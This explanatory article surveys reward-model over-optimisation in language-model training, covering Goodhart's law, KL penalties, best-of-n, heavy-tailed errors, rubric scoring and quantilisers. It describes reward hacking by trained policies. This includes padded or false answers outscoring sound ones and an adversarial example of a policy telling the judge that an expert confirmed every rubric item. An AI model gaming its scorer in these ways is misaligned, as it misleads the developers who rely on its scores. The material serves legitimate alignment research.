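# Reward-model over-optimisation and the gaming of graded scores

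## What a reward model is and what it means to over-optimise one

A reward model is a program, usually a language model itself, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots because paying people to mark every answer in a training run would cost far too much. The number is a proxy score, meaning that it stands in for what people want, and it is wrong for some answers. Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the proxy score after real quality has stopped rising or started to fall. The same problem occurs when the score comes from a marking scheme or an automatic test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering among closely related terms.

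A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. Researchers use the term "policy" for the model being trained, seen as this spread of probabilities. The "base model" is the same model before that training began.

### From comparisons to a score

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people are asked to compare answers, rather than mark them out of ten, because marks vary a good deal from one person to the next. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. For InstructGPT, the assistant described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

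To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) describes as widely applied in this kind of training. It ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a person prefers the first answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller picks A. If the labeller picks A, the loss (the quantity that fitting minimises) is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the fitting procedure makes a much larger adjustment, moving the two scores towards each other. Repeating this over tens of thousands of pairs produces a function that can score answers no person has seen.

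The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The zero point is therefore a convention, and the InstructGPT team set it so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0. The scores are also learned from noisy human comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models fitted to some of the labellers predicted the choices of the others 69.6% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful, but it leaves plenty of room for errors that an optimiser can exploit.

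### Two ways of optimising against the score

The first is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often one called PPO, for proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model, so that training maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ base model)

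where x is the prompt, y the answer and β a number that sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures the drift. Take an answer that the policy has written, work out how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the base model, and take the natural logarithm of that ratio. The average over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, in units called nats. Two identical models stand at 0 nats. At 1 nat the ratio is about 2.7 on (geometric) average.

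Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on. The InstructGPT team added it "to mitigate overoptimization".

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts its analysis from the exact solution to the penalised objective. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) mostly used β = 0.05, and at that value one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by e^20, or nearly half a billion. Real training runs need not get anywhere near this optimum, but the formula shows that the objective most strongly favours the small share of answers with the very highest scores, known as the high-reward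 tail.

Best-of-n needs no training at all. The developer draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This also shifts the distribution of answers, and a short argument gives the size of the shift. Rank every answer the base model could write by its score, and let u be the fraction that score no higher than a given answer. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by that factor. The logarithm of the factor, averaged over the answers that selection keeps, is log n + (n−1)·(−1/n), which gives

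KL = log n − (n−1)/n

With n = 100 this comes to 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. KL grows slowly with n, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats. They also warn against using KL to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning reaches a far larger KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

The formula assumes that no two answers tie and that the same answer rarely turns up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is only an upper bound on the true KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one right and one wrong. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, because further draws make no difference once one of them is right, but the formula grows without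 limit as the number of draws increases. A pass-or-fail score has the same effect even with thousands of different answers, because all passing answers tie.

### Rubrics, judges and the kinds of score

A reward model's scores come without reasons. Many developers now write the reasons down first, as a rubric: a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, then take the weighted average,

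score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

A language model drafted their rubrics, each with 7 to 20 items, from a reference answer. They fixed the weights by category: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the pitfall. A rubric with a single criterion, such as whether the final answer matches the known one, reduces to the pass-or-fail scoring common in mathematics and programming. Details vary between groups. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow negative weights for undesirable properties, but they stress that any rubric score is still a proxy.

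Suppose a 60-year-old man describes in a prompt crushing chest pain that spreads to his left arm. An invented rubric, using the weights from Gunjal and colleagues, might have five items: names a heart attack as the likely cause (1.0), tells him to call an ambulance now (1.0), explains which symptoms suggest a heart attack (0.7), mentions the usual treatment (0.3), and avoids false statements (0.9). The weights sum to 3.9. One answer correctly gives the diagnosis, the explanation and the treatment, but doesn't tell him to call an ambulance. Another gives only the diagnosis and the instruction to call an ambulance.

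| Kind of score | Rule | Explains, no ambulance | Ambulance, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 if the diagnosis is right | 1 | 1 |
| Tiered | 0 for a wrong diagnosis, 0.5 for a right one, 1 if it also tells him to call an ambulance | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted checklist | Weighted average of criteria met | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Continuous | Output of a reward model that leans towards fuller answers | 1.8 | 1.1 |

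The reward-model outputs in the last row are made up, but the checklist scores are calculated, and both answers get 2.9 of the 3.9 points. Most doctors would readily choose the second answer. Only the tiered score ranks it higher here, because whoever designed the tiers took the ambulance into account.

Graded credit, which covers every row of the table after the first, is any scoring that can give a partly successful answer something between nothing and full marks. A tiered score is the coarse version, with few levels and no distinctions within a level. A judge's rating from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues also tried as a reward, is a tiered score with more levels. A checklist can be finer than a tiered score but is still limited, since five yes-or-no items allow at most 32 different scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that coarse scoring is a problem at the top of the scale, where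 an excellent answer and a merely great one can easily get the same score.

### What goes wrong at the top

Gao and colleagues define over-optimisation as optimising against a learned reward model so hard that the true objective suffers. True quality can't be measured directly, so studies compare the reward model's score, the proxy, with a gold score from a better measure, such as fresh human judgements or a larger reward model. Typically, the gold score first rises with the proxy and later falls. Gao and colleagues describe a simple way this can happen. In the reward model's training data, longer answers were better, so the model scores length highly. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the proxy score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer improves the answers.

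Suppose the base model has four possible replies to the man with chest pain. The reward model has learned, correctly, that confident detail usually goes with quality. One of the replies, the padded one, is full of confident detail, some of it false, and advises waiting for test results.

| Reply | Share of base model's answers | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 50% | 0 | 0.2 |
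| Partial | 30% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sound | 19% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Padded | 1% | 3 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the first three replies correctly. It is wrong about one answer in a hundred, which a spot check of the base model's output would probably miss. A single draw has an average proxy score of 0.71 and an average quality of 0.44. With best-of-10, the proxy average rises to 1.99 and quality to 0.85, since most sets of ten contain a sound reply and few contain a padded one. With best-of-50, the proxy average rises to 2.39 but quality falls to 0.60. With best-of-100, the padded reply appears and wins 63% of the time. The proxy average reaches 2.63, and quality drops to 0.37, which is worse than with no selection.

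The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, average quality is 0.65 with β = 1 and 0.26 with the weaker penalty of β = 0.25.

Such a decline comes from reward hacking, in which a policy raises its proxy score by exploiting errors in the score while moving away from the intended goal. Formal definitions vary in strictness. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Nearly every real score would be hackable by this definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking when optimising the proxy has left its true reward below the base model's. In the example, best-of-50 is over-optimised but stays above the base model's 0.44, while best-of-100 falls below it and so also meets the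 second definition.

Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, but the two are easy to confuse. Stiennon and colleagues wrote "overfits" when they saw summaries get worse under heavy optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, by the same measure. The InstructGPT team had this problem with their reward model when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, and fixed it by keeping each prompt's comparisons together. An over-optimised policy can keep its high proxy score on new prompts, so exposing the fault requires a better scorer. Gao and colleagues connect the two by treating overfitting as the special case in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

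The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, Keith Hoskin reformulated it in 1996, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997.

The law doesn't specify the kind of measure, but the four replies suggest that this could matter. If the sound and padded replies share the top tier, selection no longer favours the padded one. However many answers the developer draws, the two are selected in the base model's proportion of 19 sound replies to 1 padded, and average quality settles at 0.95. But if the top tier starts at a proxy score of 3, it contains only the padded reply, and heavy selection leads to that reply just as before.

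A coarser score removes some opportunities for gaming, but it can also create others. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. If a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each clean room as 1 does no harm, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy scores a clean attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above a clean kitchen alone.

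## Mathematical results on why high proxy scores select for errors

In the simplest model, an answer's proxy score U is its true quality X plus an error Z that is independent of X. An answer can score highly because it is good or because it is overrated, and selecting for high U favours both. The balance between them depends on the distributions of X and Z, and above all on how often very large errors occur.

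### Normally distributed errors

Suppose that quality and error both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and let k = Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). The covariance of X − kU with U is Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. Knowing U therefore gives no information about X − kU, which still averages zero, and so

average of X given U = u is u · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

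Gao and colleagues prove this identity and show that it also holds approximately for errors of any shape within narrow bounds. They interpret the fraction as the share of optimisation that improves quality, while the rest selects for noise.

If true quality and error each have a variance of 1, the proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-100 gives a proxy score of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8. Selecting on quality directly would give 2.5. If the error has nine times the variance of the quality, best-of-100 gives a proxy score of 7.9 and a quality of only 0.8.

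If errors are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score still improves quality, but by less than it would without errors. When quality and error have equal variances, picking the best of 10,000 samples raises the proxy score to 5.4 and quality to 2.7, and quality keeps rising at half the rate of the proxy as selection continues. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores rose and then fell, and concluded that either the noise was not normal or another mechanism was involved.

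As selection tightens, the proxy gets worse at ranking the answers that survive. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the correlation between proxy and quality among these top-scoring answers tends to zero, though extremely slowly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign because average quality keeps rising.

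They also drop the assumption of independence. If quality X and error Z are jointly normal with covariance c, the share becomes (Var(X) + c)/(Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c). The numerator is the covariance between quality and proxy score. It is negative only if higher-scoring answers already tend to be worse before any optimisation, which a developer would notice in an ordinary spot check. So in a jointly normal model, optimising the score can't help at first and do harm later.

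### Heavy-tailed errors

Suppose a developer keeps only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t. An answer of quality 0 passes only if its error exceeds t, while an answer of quality 1 passes if its error exceeds t − 1. The table shows how many times more likely the better answer is to pass.

| Distribution of the error | t = 3 | t = 6 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 17 | 290 | over 10^43 |
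| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.03 |

With normal errors, the better answer's advantage grows as the threshold rises. With exponential errors, it stays constant, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that average quality levels off if the base qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears because an error is almost as likely to exceed 100 as 99, so an answer's quality hardly affects whether it passes.

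A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that its chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent and heavy-tailed, and very high quality is sufficiently rarer than very large error, the average quality of the selected answers returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, even though the proxy score grows without limit. The proof needs a slightly stronger condition on the tail. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Average quality can't fall below the base model's in this setting, because a better answer is never less likely to pass the threshold than a worse one.

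Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536, drawing quality and error from a range of distributions. In most cases they gave quality twice the standard deviation of the error, so that quality accounted for most of the variation in ordinary answers. When the error was normally distributed, the true quality of the selected answer rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with lognormal or Student's t errors, which are heavy-tailed, quality began to decline at an n of around 100 to 1,000, and in the sixth it peaked much later. When the error followed a Lévy distribution, which has an even heavier tail, quality never rose significantly above its starting point.

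A proxy can look excellent on ordinary answers and still fail in this way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective a developer can safely be when errors follow a power law. If the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% of answers may already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1%, which is roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

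### Why a KL penalty does not help

With light-tailed independent errors, a KL penalty works well in theory. The optimal policy weights each answer by e^(U/β), which is the product of a quality factor, e^(X/β), and an error factor, e^(Z/β). Since X and Z are independent, the error factor doesn't change the distribution of quality. The optimal policy therefore has the same average quality as it would with an error-free score and the same β, and the errors only add to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the penalty weakens, average quality grows without limit if quality has no upper bound.

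This argument holds only if the average of e^(Z/β) is finite, because otherwise the probabilities cannot be rescaled to sum to one. If the error is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite for every β, so no policy maximises the penalised objective.

Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can instead raise the total probability of answers scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, where c is any constant, and scale down the probabilities of all other answers evenly. Since the boosted answers all score above t, together they contribute at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their total probability rose. If the tail is heavy, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

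For example, suppose the base model's chance of scoring above x is 1/x³, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives answers that score above the threshold 1% of the time, compared with one time in a billion for the base model. This raises the average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000, the average rises by the same amount, but the policy gives such answers only once in 10,000 times and the divergence is 0.0024 nats. For a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, raising the average by 15 points would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

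This policy behaves exactly like the base model in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, so its average quality is practically unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality is light-tailed, its average approaches the base model's as the KL divergence goes to zero. The argument as a whole doesn't require quality and error to be independent.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which might still improve quality. They are more worried about methods that hold KL at a fixed target. In their informal model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is. Once the average reward is large, making the hacks more extreme is the most effective way to raise it further, and giving up some quality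 lowers the reward only slightly.

They tested this on a small language model, Pythia 1B. A reward model's score stood in for true quality, and the proxy was that score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. PPO training adjusted the KL penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text that somewhat overused "the". Later it wrote little except "the", and its proxy score passed a billion. Since they built the flaw into the score, the experiment shows only that training can find such a policy. They add that clipping the reward would have prevented the result.

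Penalties other than KL may do better. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. An answer's probability then rises as a power of its reward instead of exponentially. This keeps the proxy score from growing without limit for a class of reward tails that includes some heavy ones, but not power laws.

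### The tails of real reward models

To find out whether the theorem applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat, which are closer to what a policy would produce.

The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were approximately normally distributed, as were Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the standard diagnostics were inconclusive about whether the tail was heavy in the technical sense.

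Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed to bypass chatbot safeguards. The sequences it found had only modest rewards and were extremely improbable under the base model. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Simply selecting high-scoring random samples would gain far more for the same divergence.

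This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a problem for these two models, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2,000 possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Scores with an upper limit, such as a rubric's weighted average, can't have a heavy upper tail, so if optimising them makes answers worse, something other than catastrophic Goodhart must be the cause.

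Kwa and colleagues think the decline that Gao and colleagues observed most likely happened because the errors were not independent of quality, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the relationship between a goal and its proxy.

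Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the normal model, where selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. For example, a reward model might have learned from a few careless comparisons to give a small bonus to answers that open with a greeting. The highest-scoring answers would then open with greetings more often than they should, and be slightly worse than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

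Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches answers unlike those for which the relationship between the proxy and true quality was observed. The proxy may have been a simplification that worked only over the ordinary range, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. Suppose that in a reward model's training data, answers with two or three references were better than answers with none. Optimisation could then produce answers with thirty references, most of them irrelevant. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to be the main cause of the fall in their gold scores.

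Causal Goodhart can occur well within the ordinary range. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be longer, so length correlates with quality in the data without causing it. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the policy learns to write more without adding information.

In adversarial Goodhart, a second party acts on the measure for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which the person in charge creates the problem by rewarding the measure, and the other party then raises it by changing something that person had assumed would stay constant. For example, a policy might insert a sentence telling the judge that an expert has already confirmed every rubric item. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial Goodhart from the models they studied in 2022, and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of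 it.

The categories overlap, and several can occur in a single training run, but separating them is useful because they call for different responses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest to deal with, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the example with equal variances, a developer who sees a proxy score of 3.5 can predict a quality of 1.8. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the correction improves the forecast while the same answer still ranks first. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden, and data from ordinary answers may give no sign of it.

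### When a proxy is unhackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, though ties are allowed. A score that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does meets this condition, and so does a constant score, which is useless. They prove that no other proxy is unhackable if the set of possible policies includes every small variation on some policy.

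To be unhackable, a proxy has to rank mixtures of answers correctly as well as single answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true qualities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. The proxy ranks the answers correctly, and its only error is 0.1 on the middle one. But switching from a policy that always gives the middle answer to one that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time raises the proxy score from 0.5 to 0.55 while lowering the true quality from 0.6 to 0.55, so the proxy is hackable.

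More generally, a policy's average score is a linear function of the probabilities it gives to the answers, so policies with equal average scores lie on a flat surface in the space of probabilities. If the surfaces for the proxy and the true reward are not parallel, some small change in the probabilities raises one score and lowers the other. If they are parallel and the scores rise in the same direction, the proxy is the true reward on a different scale. For tasks with many steps, Skalse and colleagues make the same argument, replacing the answer probabilities with how often a policy takes each action in each situation.

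Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't rule out hacking, since these sets also contain small variations in every direction. Making the score coarser doesn't rule it out either. Skalse and colleagues show that a step function is hackable as a proxy for a smoothly varying reward. By the same reasoning, any tiered score that puts answers of different quality in one tier is hackable when the policy can mix answers freely.

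The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, such as a few saved versions of a model. Skalse and colleagues claimed that a useful, non-identical and unhackable proxy always exists if at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' behaviour, expressed as visit counts, not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only agree with the true ranking, reverse it or call a tie, and none of these options meets all three requirements.

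Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a disagreement about two policies even if training would never reach them, and it treats a tiny loss of quality the same as a disastrous one. A hackable score also won't necessarily be hacked. The definition is therefore of little use for choosing between realistic scores. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses the looser test from *Correlated Proxies* to prove that its repaired reward functions are not hackable, which could not be proved under the stricter definition.

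### Assumptions that fail in practice

Many of these results concern exact optimisation or selection without limit. Real training stops early and follows a path that depends on the algorithm, so a policy may never reach the answers that cause problems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a model in which a sufficiently capable optimiser causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the optimiser's capabilities are suitably limited, then however little information is allowed, some proxy will improve on the present situation.

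The mathematical models also keep the proxy fixed while the policy changes. Developers can instead collect new judgements on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, which may correct errors the policy has exploited. Gao and colleagues estimate from their fitted curves that repeated retraining would reduce the loss they attribute to extremal Goodhart, but not the loss they attribute to regressional Goodhart. They didn't test this, and the estimate assumes that the curves keep the same shape after each round of retraining.

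Independence is the assumption most clearly at odds with the evidence. It would mean that a reward model makes the same kinds of error on excellent answers as on mediocre ones. Kwa and colleagues construct a simple case in which the errors depend on quality. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

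If a developer keeps only answers with a proxy score above 1, about 37% of them, their average quality is 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 leaves about 5% of the answers, with an average quality of only 0.34. Most of these are mediocre answers with lucky scores, because excellent answers are rarer. Under still heavier selection, average quality recovers slowly and only a little. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the least luck to pass the threshold. With independent light-tailed errors of the kind their theorem covers, average quality would rise without limit.

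Dependence between error and quality can also make the effect of heavy tails worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which the lowest-quality answers are the most likely to have very large positive errors. Optimising the proxy then drives quality to its minimum, well below the base model's average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which average quality falls without limit. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so a developer who checked only the mean and variance would find nothing wrong with the proxy.

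## Mathematical results on graded and tiered scores

Even a score with an upper limit, such as a rubric score, can rank answers in the wrong order or give equal marks to answers that differ in quality. The harm from either error depends on where on the scale it occurs.

### Errors among the best answers

Zhang and colleagues measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the base model's answers to the same prompt, so an answer of quality 0.9 beats 90% of them. The base model's answers are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a policy's average quality equals its win rate, the chance that one of its answers beats a random answer from the base model. The proxy score in their theorem depends only on true quality and is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it can change the ranking but creates no ties.

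At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the policy weights an answer with proxy score u by e^(u/β), which gives

win rate = ∫ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and g(u) is the true quality of answers with proxy score u. The KL divergence depends only on β, because shuffling the ranking doesn't change how the scores are distributed. The theorem therefore compares good and bad proxies at the same distance from the base model.

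For a proxy that ranks every answer correctly, the formula gives the following figures.

| β | Share of the policy's answers in the top tenth | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 0.99 | 3.6 |

Best-of-n behaves similarly. With n = 10, 65% of the selected answers come from the top tenth.

If the proxy reverses the order of the answers within the bottom tenth of the scale and ranks all the others correctly, the win rate falls by about one part in a million when β = 0.1. The same reversal in the top tenth lowers it by 0.01, which is about 8,100 (e^9) times as much.

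If the proxy reverses the order of the top share c, the win rate tends to 1 − c as β falls, because the highest proxy score belongs to the worst answer in that share. With c = 0.1, the win rate peaks at about 0.925 near β = 0.04 and then falls to 0.90. This over-optimisation is mild, since the base model's win rate is 0.5 and the reversal never moves an answer outside the top tenth. More generally, the win rate tends to the true rank of the answer with the highest proxy score, so a single terrible answer at the top can do much more harm.

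Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks only the best answers correctly, but this depends on how far training goes. With β = 0.1, a proxy that ranks the top tenth correctly and the other 90% exactly backwards has a win rate of only 0.64, compared with 0.90 for a perfect proxy. With β = 0.02, at a KL divergence of 2.9 nats, its win rate is 0.974, compared with 0.98 for a perfect proxy. A policy has to move some way from the base model before most of its answers come from the part of the scale that the proxy ranks correctly. Zhang and colleagues find that when the proxy ranks the top 40% correctly, the win rate stays close to the best achievable.

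### A tied top tier

The theorem doesn't cover tiered scores, because it assumes that scores are evenly spread. The same exponential weights apply, though, and the effect of a tie is easy to calculate, although Zhang and colleagues do not do so. Give the best share c of the base model's answers a score of 1 and all others a score of 0. At the optimum, the policy's chance of giving a top-tier answer is

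c·e^(1/β) / (c·e^(1/β) + 1 − c)

This tends to 1 as β falls. Every answer in the tier has the same weight, so the policy ends up as the base model restricted to the top tier. The ranks of its answers are spread evenly between 1 − c and 1, so its win rate is 1 − c/2. Its KL divergence can't exceed log(1/c).

With c = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 2.3 nats. The table compares three ways of scoring the answers in the top tenth when the proxy is correct everywhere else.

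| Order within the top tenth | Win rate at 2.3 nats | Win rate as β tends to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.963 | 1.00 |
| Tied | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reversed | 0.925 | 0.90 |

At the same KL divergence, the tied score does only 0.013 worse than a perfect ranking. The perfect ranking's lead grows as the policy moves further from the base model, but the tied score does not reward moving further.

Whether to break the tie depends on how reliable the finer ranking is. If it is correct on a share a of prompts and backwards on the rest, the win rate tends to 0.9 + 0.1a, which beats the tie only if a is above one half. On any single prompt, the finer ranking does better than the tie in the limit if the answer it ranks first belongs in the upper half of the tier.

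A narrower tier has a higher theoretical win rate, reaching 0.995 at c = 0.01. This assumes that the tier contains the best 1% of answers, which is unlikely if errors are heavy-tailed.

### Quantilisers and the cost bound

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a decision rule, the quantiliser, that produces exactly this policy. It ranks the available actions by a proxy, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a share q of the probability in a base distribution, and picks one of these at random according to their relative probabilities in that distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the problem with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without taking into account whether it causes a crash.

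A quantiliser never makes any action more than 1/q times as probable as it was. For any cost that can't be negative, it follows that

average cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) · average cost under the base distribution

A quantiliser limits expected harm even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the base model's answers recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. With q = 0.1, a quantiliser recommends such a dose at most once in 1,000 answers, even if the score rates every such answer highly. A finely graded score sets no fixed limit on how much more probable an answer can become. In the setting of Zhang and colleagues, when β is small, the KL-penalised optimum makes the top-scoring answer about 1/β times as probable as it is under the base model, and this factor keeps growing as the penalty weakens.

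Taylor also proved that, of all policies that make no action more than 1/q times as probable, the quantiliser has the highest average proxy score. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains this result. If the proxy ranks answers correctly, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has a win rate of 0.95. Best-of-10 and exponential weighting with β = 0.1 also make no answer more than about ten times as probable, but their win rates are 0.91 and 0.90.

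The bound is useful only if the base model rarely gives harmful answers. If a harmful answer already appears 5% of the time, a tenfold increase could raise that to 50%. A quantiliser with q = 1 imitates the base distribution, so it adds no risk and no improvement.

### When faulty answers reach the top tier

Suppose that 10% of the base model's answers are good and another 1% are faulty but look good enough to get full marks, so that both kinds are in the top tier. The KL-penalised optimum preserves their 10:1 ratio, so as the penalty weakens, the faulty share of the policy's answers tends to 1/11, or about 9%. This is about a ninefold increase, the largest that the cost bound allows for a tier of this size. If the good answers are the best tenth and the faulty ones are the worst hundredth, the win rate tends to 0.86. This example extends the tied-tier calculation and does not come from any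 of the papers.

A finer score could do better or much worse. The policy would stop producing faulty answers if the score ranked every good answer above every faulty one, but it would eventually produce only faulty answers if the score ranked those highest.

The 9% figure relies on the KL penalty, which preserves the base model's proportions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training without this penalty. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each answer. An accepted error is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The average reward depends only on how often the verifier accepts, so a policy that gives only correct answers and one that gives only accepted errors can both have a perfect score. Which policy training reaches depends on the path it takes.

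The simplest example has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable parameter. Training follows the exact gradient of the reward. If the correct answer has probability g and the accepted error has probability h, the logarithm of h/g changes at the rate (1 − g − h)(h − g). The accepted error's probability therefore rises relative to the correct answer's only if the error starts out more probable.

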